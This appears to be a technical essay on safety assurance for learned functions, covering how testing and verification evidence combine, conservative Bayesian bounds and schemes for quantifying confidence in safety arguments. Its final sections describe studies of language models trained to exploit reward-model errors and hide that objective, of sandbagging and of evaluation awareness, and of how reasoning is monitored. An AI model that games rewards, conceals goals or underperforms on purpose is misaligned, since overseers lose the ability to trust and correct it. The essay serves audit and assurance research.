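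The example is not as typical as it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle as positive, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they print make it negative. The oracle is wrong 29 per cent of the time if the specification is wrong, and 62 per cent of the time if it is right. Each is therefore more likely to be right when the other is wrong, which few engineers could count on. If the overall chances of a wrong specification (35 per cent) and a wrong oracle (50 per cent) stay the same, repeating the calculation with other associations gives smaller gains in confidence.

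| Oracle wrong if specification is wrong | Oracle wrong if specification is right | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (as printed) | 62% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| 71% | 38% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

In the last row, where the association is positive and equally strong, the second line removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

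Multiplying the doubts is far too optimistic even in the middle row, where errors in the specification and the oracle are independent. Part of the reason is that it treats the low initial doubt of 0.20 as if the evidence had produced it. A completely uninformative line would leave the doubt at 0.20, yet multiplying by 0.20 would cut the doubt remaining after the other line to a fifth.

Other examples in the paper do have a positive association. In these, the specification and the oracle have the same chance of being right.

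| Chance that each is right | Chance that both are wrong | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 60% | 22% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 42% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Adding verification to testing reduces the doubt by about a sixth in the first row and a twentieth in the last. The second line of evidence helps less when an assessor has less trust in the specification and the oracle, which is also when they would most want it.

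### When good news lowers confidence

A second line can even reduce confidence. Suppose that for the 100 systems above, the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is wrong, and that flawed systems have the same range of failure probabilities under either specification. If the engineers only test, 67.1 systems pass: 40 perfect and 7.1 flawed ones with a correct specification, and all 20 with a wrong one. Of these, 5.92 are unsafe, so the doubt is 8.8 per cent.

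Now the engineers also verify the systems. Verification removes the 7.1 flawed systems with a right specification, but the tests had already shown nearly all of these to be safe enough. It removes none of the systems with a wrong specification, which include almost all the unsafe ones. The doubt therefore rises to 5.89/60, or 9.8 per cent. An engineer whose system passes verification should now be slightly less confident in it than before, even though verification worked as intended.

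Littlewood and Wright found a much more extreme case by numerical search. In it, an expert starts with a confidence of 0.80. A successful verification alone would raise it to 0.966, and 10,006 passed tests alone would raise it to 0.9996. Both together raise it only to 0.967. So once the tests have passed, a successful verification increases the expert's doubt almost ninetyfold.

This result follows from the expert's prior beliefs. The expert is almost certain that the specification is right, but expects fewer than 1 in 100 systems built to a right specification to be perfect. Verification against a right specification rejects nearly every flawed system, so a pass would be very unlikely, whereas a pass against a wrong specification is certain. Before any tests, a pass is therefore about 118 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a right one, so it suggests that the specification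 is wrong.

The expert puts the probability of a wrong specification at 0.04 per cent after the tests and 3.7 per cent after the verification. The expert also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, in which case the passed tests provide no evidence, and that most systems built to a wrong specification are unsafe.

The same can happen with a single line of evidence. In another example, 17,921 passed tests lower confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because the expert begins to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. The probability that the oracle is wrong rises from under 1 per cent to 47 per cent.

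Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such beliefs. The expert would have to be nearly certain about the specification, and also believe that many systems with a wrong specification would fail on almost every demand. They also note that their cautious assumptions may exaggerate the effect, and they leave open whether it occurs in practice. The beliefs needed in the version with 100 systems are less peculiar, but confidence there falls by only one percentage point. A second line of evidence that adds almost nothing is probably a more common problem than one that does serious harm.

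Passed tests cannot lower confidence in every kind of claim. If the claim is that the system is perfect, a true claim guarantees that the tests succeed, so

P(perfect | tests passed) = P(perfect) / P(tests passed),

which is never smaller than P(perfect). The paradox needs a weaker claim, such as fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Some systems that satisfy this claim are flawed, so evidence that favours perfect systems can count against them.

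### When labels are both specification and oracle

Littlewood and Wright did not study learned functions, so the conclusions here about the lane-change network are inferred from their model. Their numbers do not apply to the network, because they consider only systems that pass every test and the network is certain to make some errors. The doubt shared by the two lines of evidence is still present, and is probably stronger for a learned function.

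Engineers can at least write the specification and build the oracle separately for conventional software, but the labels for a learned function often serve as both, since the network is trained and tested with them. Companies usually buy these labels from outside firms, according to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021). If the labels have a consistent fault, the specification and the oracle are both wrong, as in the last column of the table of 100 systems.

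An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of a second check. Of 100 lane-change networks, 20 are too unreliable to use. In one project in ten, the tracking software records every lane change late, so the labels are wrong, and any network then passes any check that uses them. When the labels are sound, an unreliable network has a 5 per cent chance of passing the accuracy test and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of passing a second, weaker check. Reliable networks always pass both.

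| Checks the network has passed | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Accuracy test | 3.5% |
| Accuracy test and a weak check that uses the same labels | 2.8% |
| Accuracy test and a perfect check that uses the same labels | 2.4% |
| Accuracy test and a weak check that does not use them | 1.1% |

The weak check with a separate basis adds more confidence than the perfect check that uses the same labels. De Candido's clustering index compares clusters with the labels, so it would belong in the second row. A proof that small measurement errors do not change the output needs no labels, but it supports a much narrower claim. The best second line of evidence may be another accuracy test, in which different people mark the lane changes in video from a different source.

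The paradox may have a counterpart too. No network can predict every lane change four to six seconds ahead, so if one scored 99.9 per cent on these early windows, an engineer should suspect that information about the answer had leaked into the inputs. No such warning sign appears when a label is wrong and the network has learned the same mistake. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles built with language models can similarly be wrong without any sign of error if they rely only on the model's own knowledge.

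### Worst-case bounds

Littlewood and Wright's model has twelve parameters besides the limit in the claim, and few experts could justify a number for each. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduces its approach with a problem from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. The main protection system's software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The regulators eventually accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident in the stricter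 figure could treat the weaker one as certain.

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system always fails if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

For this to be at most 1 in 1,000, an assessor would need to be 99.91 per cent confident in a claim of 1 in 10,000, which is much more than "reasonably confident".

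The bound improves quickly once the system has passed some tests, because a system that always fails would have failed them. After n passed tests, it is the largest value, over all z, of

[(1 − x) y (1 − y)ⁿ + x z (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x (1 − z)ⁿ].

Here z is the failure probability of the bad system that the assessor still has to allow for. It must be high enough to do harm but low enough that the system could pass the tests. With 50 passed tests and 99 per cent confidence in a limit of 0.0005, the worst value of z is about 0.02, or one failure in 50 demands. The table gives the bound on the probability of failure for y = 0.0005.

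| Passed tests | 90% confident in the limit | 99% confident | 99% confident, with a 50% chance of perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the two middle columns, no number of tests can bring the bound below 0.0005, because the assessor has expressed no belief about smaller values. In the last column, the assessor also gives the system a 50 per cent chance of being perfect, so the bound keeps falling as tests are added. A second line of evidence can support such a belief. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert might justify some chance of perfection by a simple design and formal verification.

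This route is mostly unavailable for learned functions, since nobody can plausibly believe that a lane-change network is perfect. The method also requires a perfect test oracle, so its caution covers the assessor's beliefs but not the labels. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes this caution as "relative, not absolute". The worst case depends on the evidence, the statistical model and the claim, so a bound that is cautious for one claim may not be for another.

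### Long runs without failure

The table assumes that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor doubts this. In its model, a failure on one demand can make a failure on the next more likely. In the extreme case, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure probability of 0.001 would then have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million tests, the same as its chance of passing one test.

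If an assessor gives even a small probability to this kind of clustering, the worst-case confidence rises with the number of passed tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. Enough independent results would almost certainly have exposed a bad system, so the remaining danger is that the results are not independent. Salako and Zhao mention that such a run of successes could come from tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures. The effect resembles Littlewood and Wright's paradox, but it does not require an expert with strange opinions about specifications.

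In the companion study *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a run without failures can give less confidence than a run with a few, since a few failures are at least evidence that the tests can find them.

The lane-change network's test results are almost certainly clustered. An hour of tracking one vehicle yields 90,000 windows, but neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so the network will usually be right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Using 90,000 as the number of tests in a formula that assumes independence would be a serious mistake. Counting whole manoeuvres is better, though manoeuvres in the same traffic jam may still be related.

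### Applications to automated driving

Several researchers have used conservative Bayesian inference to combine tests with other evidence about learned systems. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), verification and other development work supply partial beliefs, which operational data then update. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to automated vehicles that have had a few failures, an extension that is essential for learned functions.

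According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), evidence other than road tests makes much difference only if it justifies very strong beliefs before the tests begin. A good clustering index could hardly do that. It may be more practical to release a system in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale justifies the next step. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and cites a version that uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk along the way.

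Most recently, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some records give only the total number of failures. Even a cautious treatment of that total can lead to conclusions that are far too optimistic.

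In one example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that fewer than about 1 in 10 billion decisions are wrong. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. If the assessor ignores the type of failure, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore the earlier confidence. If the assessor distinguishes between types of failure and can set a minimum rate for each, it takes about 10 trillion. Without such minimum rates, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, so a single miss could mean that the monitor is bad.

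When records don't show which failures were false alarms and which were misses, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures between the two types and using the lowest result. It is easier to record the types from the start. For lane changes, this would mean counting missed changes and false alarms separately.

They also discuss how to establish the right answer after the fact. If the monitor allows an action, one can usually observe what happens next. If it intervenes, the intervention may remove the danger, and someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A lane-change function has the same problem. Suppose it predicts that a vehicle will pull in, and the automated car leaves a larger gap. The other driver may then pull in because of the gap, and the prediction will count as correct.

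Salako and Muhammad state that their work does not model uncertainty in such labels, so one of the newest methods for learned classifiers still does not address Littlewood and Wright's central problem. Research on language models has a similar gap. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, also use sets of possible prior beliefs, but assume that tasks are independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists diverse arguments for one claim as a topic for further study, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) repeats the warning that diverse evidence need not be independent.

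Until better methods exist, an engineer can add the doubt about the labels by hand, using Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious rule that a claim counts as false whenever its assumptions are false. Suppose the tests leave a doubt of 5 per cent if the labels are sound, and the engineer puts the probability of a serious fault in the labels at 2 per cent. The total doubt is then at most 0.98 × 5 + 2 = 6.9 per cent. More tests with the same labels can reduce the 5 per cent, but only a separate check of the labels can reduce the 2 per cent.

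## Can confidence in the whole argument be given as a number?

A safety argument for the lane-change network contains many claims about the recordings, the labels, the tests and the rest of the car. A manager deciding whether to sell the car would like a single figure for confidence in the top claim. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed several schemes for calculating this figure from the evidence upwards.

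### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose the top claim needs ten other claims to be true, and an assessor has 95 per cent confidence in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599,

or about 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for all ten together, the assessor would need 99.5 per cent for each.

If the claims may depend on each other, the assessor can add the doubts instead. Ten doubts of 5 per cent add up to 50 per cent, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 50 per cent however the claims are related. It can be as high as 95 per cent if the claims are always true or false together.

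Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations in earlier work but no longer recommend either for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). The calculated confidence falls as the argument grows, almost regardless of its content. A team that replaces one vague claim with five precise ones, each with its own evidence, may get a lower figure than if it had left the claim vague.

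### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent dependence between claims, as in Littlewood and Wright's model of testing and verification. Some researchers generate the network automatically from the claim tree. Bloomfield and Rushby object that a claim tree does not contain the dependencies, so somebody who understands the system has to add them.

Such a network needs a table of conditional probabilities for each dependent quantity, and a mistake in a table is easy to miss. Bloomfield and Rushby's example seems to contain one. They report that the tests accept an incorrect system 33 per cent of the time, or 13 per cent if the assessors first confirm that the specification is testable. The printed tables give about 14 and 8 per cent. Their figures follow if an incorrect system passes the tests 86 per cent of the time when the test oracle is bad, so the printed value of 30 is probably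 a typing error. The error does little harm here, because they say the probabilities were "plucked from the air" to illustrate the method. In a real safety argument with dozens of tables, a similar error could affect a decision.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A confidence of 50 per cent may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases. For a single claim, the assessor divides a total mass of 1 among "true", "false" and "either". With masses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the belief in the claim is 0.6. Its plausibility is 0.9, which is 1 minus the 0.1 belief that it is false.

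Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and scaling up the rest to a total of 1. This can give strange results. Suppose two engineers investigate why a network missed a lane change. The first puts 0.99 on bad labels and 0.01 on a faulty sensor. The second puts 0.99 on unfamiliar traffic and 0.01 on a faulty sensor. The sensor is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule gives it a mass of 1, although both thought it very unlikely. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) cites Audun Jøsang's argument that the rule is right for combining constraints. On that view, the rule would suit this example only if each engineer had excluded the other's main explanation.

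Jøsang's subjective logic offers different operators for different situations. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1, and a base rate, which is the probability one would assume without evidence. An engineer can calculate an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

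Suppose the lane-change network warns in time before 8 of 8 lane changes in one test and 7 of 8 in another. The opinions that it will warn in time are (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If the tests are independent, the engineer can combine them by cumulative fusion:

- k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ = 0.36
- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / k = 0.30 / 0.36 ≈ 0.833
- d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / k = 0.02 / 0.36 ≈ 0.056
- u = u₁u₂ / k = 0.04 / 0.36 ≈ 0.111

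Pooling the observations, 15 favourable and one unfavourable, gives the same opinion. If the tests are dependent, for example because they use mostly the same recordings, averaging fusion is the appropriate operator, and the uncertainty stays at 0.2.

| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.935 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.833 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
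| Averaging fusion | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.200 |

The test results are the same in every row, but the uncertainty differs by a factor of more than four. The engineer therefore has to justify the choice of rule as well as the evidence.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend subjective logic to a whole claim tree and also assign opinions to the inferences between claims. In their example, each inference has a belief of 0.95 if its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim gets a belief of only 0.86, with an uncertainty of 0.14. With more realistic evidence, it gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. They caution that cumulative fusion and the operators for "and" and "or" assume independent evidence, and that evidence is often not independent when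 several metrics use the same dataset or model. De Candido's checks have this problem, since they share recordings and labels.

### Test results as opinions

Herd and Burton use subjective logic to show how much uncertainty a single performance figure can leave out. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* explains their method with a network that recognises construction signs. The network finds 470 signs and misses 10, so its recall is 98 per cent. The corresponding opinion is about 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. This opinion defines a probability distribution over the true recall. The lower end of the distribution's 95 per cent interval is 96 per cent, which would be a more cautious figure to use.

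They then take into account how far one can trust the measurement, using an operator called trust discounting. If t is the belief that the source is trustworthy, the version they use turns an opinion (b, d, u) into

(tb, td, 1 − t + tu).

An engineer could use this when the labels are doubtful. With t = 0.9, the opinion about the signs becomes (0.878, 0.019, 0.104), so most of the lost belief turns into uncertainty.

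Discounting can never raise belief. In the sign example, the secondary measurement is the network's calibration, or how well its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. The calibration is very good, but including it lowers the cautious estimate of recall from 96 to about 95 per cent. A team that never measured calibration could report the higher figure, so two teams' results are comparable only if both included the same secondary measurements.

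Moving from a metric to a claim is also difficult. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) take a detector that finds 2,334 traffic cones and misses 106, and turn these counts into the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) on a claim about its performance, before adding uncertainty for the quality of the dataset. But 0.9558 is essentially the rate at which the detector finds cones. The same counts would make it almost certainly true that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of cones, and almost certainly false that it finds at least 98 per cent. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) acknowledge that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements.

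Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also update the opinion while the car is driving. Belief rises while the share of missed cones stays below a threshold and drops immediately when the share exceeds it. They depart from Bayesian updating to get this fast reaction. The updated figure may therefore be useful as an alarm, but one should not treat it as the probability that the claim is true.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

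Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve schemes in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a report for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods such as Jøsang's, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each scheme's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine schemes. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this purpose.

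One counterexample is a safety argument that covers 21 hazards. The evidence about one hazard is almost entirely unfavourable, but the scheme still scores the support for the top claim at 0.765, compared with 0.801 if all the evidence is favourable. Describing 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard then lowers the figure to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same.

In another scheme, the claim that a system is safe depends on whether the list of hazards is complete. Yet when the assessor's confidence that the list is complete drops from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety drops only from 90.0 per cent to 86.4 per cent. A third scheme can give very high confidence in a hazard log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another. One item on its checklist is satisfied if information about their competence exists, even if that information shows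 they are incompetent.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the figures help people decide whether to put a system into service. They found little:

- Some papers relied on the mathematical properties of the underlying theory. These do not show that the results are accurate.
- One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students. The scheme's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one category on a five-point scale, about as much as the students differed from themselves when they repeated a judgement. However, the team used the students' answers to set the scheme's parameters, and it is unclear whether it tested the scheme on separate data.
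- Another team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the scheme would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight were neutral. This measures their opinion of the scheme, not its accuracy.

Few of the papers specified how to use the confidence figure. An assessor who calculates 80 per cent confidence would not know whether that is enough to release a car.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a scheme for quantifying confidence may fail on a few contrived examples and still work well on ordinary arguments, but they place the burden of proof on its proponents. They suggest three tests. Results should be similar when different assessors evaluate the same argument, and when different acceptable arguments are made for the same system. Systems whose arguments receive higher confidence should also have fewer accidents, although it would be hard to collect enough data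 to check this because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

### Assurance 2.0: soundness before probability

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the use of numbers with the example of the American invasion at the Bay of Pigs, before which people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge the danger of relying on numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals at low temperatures.

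They reply to Graydon and Holloway that the other schemes use a single calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. Their own method, Assurance 2.0, separates these tasks:

1. Assessors check whether each claim follows from the claims below it, and whether the evidence is strong enough to accept as true.
2. They search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or an inference. They must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. Ten minor warnings from a program that analyses code might be acceptable, but a hundred might not.
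3. Only then do they estimate probabilities, mainly to find weak points, compare arguments and decide where more work is worth the cost.

In the example with 21 hazards, the first step would lead the assessors to reject the claim with unfavourable evidence, so they would never calculate a probability. Assurance 2.0 treats the completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the inference to work, and multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence in the sideclaim. With 90 per cent confidence in the other claims, the result is 89.9 per cent if confidence in the list's completeness is 99.9 per cent, and 0.09 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

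Graydon and Holloway also criticised averaging. Two claims with 95 and 50 per cent confidence average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the first into ten claims with 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because confidence in each part of a divided test campaign would be lower than in the whole. Their weighted formula is a better answer. It keeps the result at 72.5 per cent if the ten parts together have the same weight as the original claim, although the engineer then has to justify the weights.

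These replies deal with the counterexamples, but Assurance 2.0 now depends mostly on its first step, in which somebody has to decide when uncertain evidence is strong enough to count as true. Two careful assessors may disagree about that. Bloomfield and Rushby also present no experiment or historical study to show that their figures improve decisions, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence remains unmet. In research that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites, 13 of 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive opinion.

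### Argument by diversity

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method has a separate formula for a claim supported by several different methods. They imagine all the scenarios in which the claim could be false, and give each a weight according to how likely the assessor thinks it is. Each such scenario is a concern, and each method removes some of them. For the logical assessment, the evidence from every method must be sound. For the numerical one, what counts is how many concerns the methods remove together:

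conf(A and B together) = conf(A) + conf(B) − overlap.

The overlap is the share of concerns that both methods remove. If the methods are independent, it equals conf(A) × conf(B), and the remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. The remaining doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

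They then multiply by 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent, which gives 89.5 per cent. They conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But 89.5 per cent is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, which makes no sense if the only problem is that the methods overlap. Even if static analysis adds nothing, the 95 per cent from testing remains, so a more sensible calculation would be 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95 ≈ 99.1 per cent.

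The product of the doubts can also be far too optimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, like the doubts in Littlewood and Wright's model, include what the assessor believed before seeing the evidence, so multiplying them counts that belief twice.

The choice of formula matters at least as much as the individual figures. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three claims that have confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent. Some of their results are:

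| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All are needed, independent | Product of confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| The strongest removes every concern that the others remove | Highest confidence | 90% |
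| Each independently removes concerns about the whole claim | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

De Candido's checks on data, features and design mostly support different claims that are all needed, so the second row fits them better than the last. An engineer who called them "diverse" and used the last row's formula would reduce the calculated doubt from almost 39 per cent to 0.3 per cent without any new evidence.

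### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part claims that if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. That requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more days, and shutting the model down within another day. With its sideclaims, this part of the argument has seven components, to which the study assigns illustrative confidences between 60 and 90 per cent.

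Multiplying the seven confidence figures gives 17 per cent. The doubts total 150 per cent, so adding them gives a lower limit of zero. For 95 per cent confidence in the claim, each component would need about 99.3 per cent, and the claim is only a small part of the whole argument. According to the study, such confidence is likely to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events.

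Bloomfield and Rushby later returned to this example with their new method and found that multiplication is the right formula, because each stage depends on the success of the one before. The low result is therefore not due to an overly cautious formula.

The study also suggests obtaining the individual figures with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider each other's reasons and revise their answers. Here language models take the place of the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. They are not necessarily more accurate, because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always gives medium confidence is also perfectly repeatable.

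According to the study, the calculation is still useful for deciding which doubts to tackle first. One defeater is that attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and refuting it would raise confidence from 17 to 25 per cent. Another is that managers may delay a shutdown under pressure, and refuting it would raise confidence only to 20 per cent. Ranking doubts this way depends less on the exact figures than deciding whether to release the model would.

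According to the study, results might improve if several diverse sub-arguments supported the same claim. If each of the seven components had two independent lines of evidence, the doubts about the two lines could be multiplied, and each line would need only about 91.5 per cent confidence for the whole argument to reach 95 per cent. But if each component had a 1 per cent chance of a single mistake invalidating both its lines, overall confidence could not exceed about 93 per cent, however strong the individual lines were.

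## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

A large language model is also a learned function. Developers first train it to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of text, and then train it on example answers and on rewards for good ones. Each of De Candido's three targets has a counterpart for language models, and AI companies already combine evidence on all of them. But the different pieces of evidence are more likely to share weaknesses than those for the lane-change network, because a language model can detect that it is being tested and because developers often use one model to grade another.

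| | Lane-change network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Comparing recordings from two countries | Searching training documents, checking the tasks used in training |
| Features | Clustering of embeddings | Sparse autoencoders, logit lens, activation oracles |
| Design | Autoencoders joined by written rules | Reasoning that the model writes out before it answers |
| Behaviour | Accuracy on recorded windows | Test conversations and simulated jobs |

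The methods for features are meant to translate activations into something people can read. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show which words those activations already make likely. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe activations in plain language.

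Written-out reasoning is the closest thing to the readable rules of the lane-change detector, but no rule makes the answer follow from the reasoning. In December 2025, *monitoring monitorability*, a study published by OpenAI, found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, though this would take more computing. The study also found that training by rewards did not materially reduce monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitorability can decline from one model to the next, so developers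 have to check it again each time, whereas the detector's rules stay the same when an engineer retrains its networks.

### Vaguer requirements

The right answer for a lane change is known six seconds later, but most conversations have no comparable outcome to check against. For example, auditors have looked for models that defer to users who are wrong, even about small things. Nobody can derive how many of these small errors an assistant may let pass from a physical quantity such as braking distance. People who agree on every fact about a conversation may still disagree about whether the model behaved well.

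A large language model's operational design domain is barely limited, since users can ask about anything. Developers therefore state some of their main safety claims negatively, for example that a model is free of serious misalignment, meaning tendencies they did not intend and would not accept. A test can refute such a claim by finding one bad example, but no list of test situations is enough to establish it.

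Partial specifications still help. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the constitution the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models asks them to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. This is an invariant, which an engineer can check by giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test.

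### A blind audit of a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on combined methods is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, who planted a fault in a language model and asked four teams to find it. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Marks and colleagues trained their language model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in reward models, even when users would not want the result. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favour this. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

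The teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the answers. The fourth team did not find the objective, but the other three did, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it.

The fourth team had access to neither the internals nor the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered more, or that an audit needs the internals. A single team may also have been unlucky. The training data contained documents that openly described the reward models' supposed errors, so a team with access could find the fault by searching for the right words. A tendency that arises by accident in ordinary training would probably not be described in the data.

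### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into a model with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if a judge model found the behaviour among those guesses.

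| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatic attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an intervention on the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

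The three best sets of tools all work from outside the model. Tools that examine the model's internals helped only with some models. On models that Sheshadri and colleagues had made using documents and the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered it slightly.

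The fourth team in the earlier experiment may just have used the wrong prompts, but the kind of fault matters too. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' behaviour was not enough to identify the sandbagging ones, as one would expect of a fault that misleads behavioural tests.

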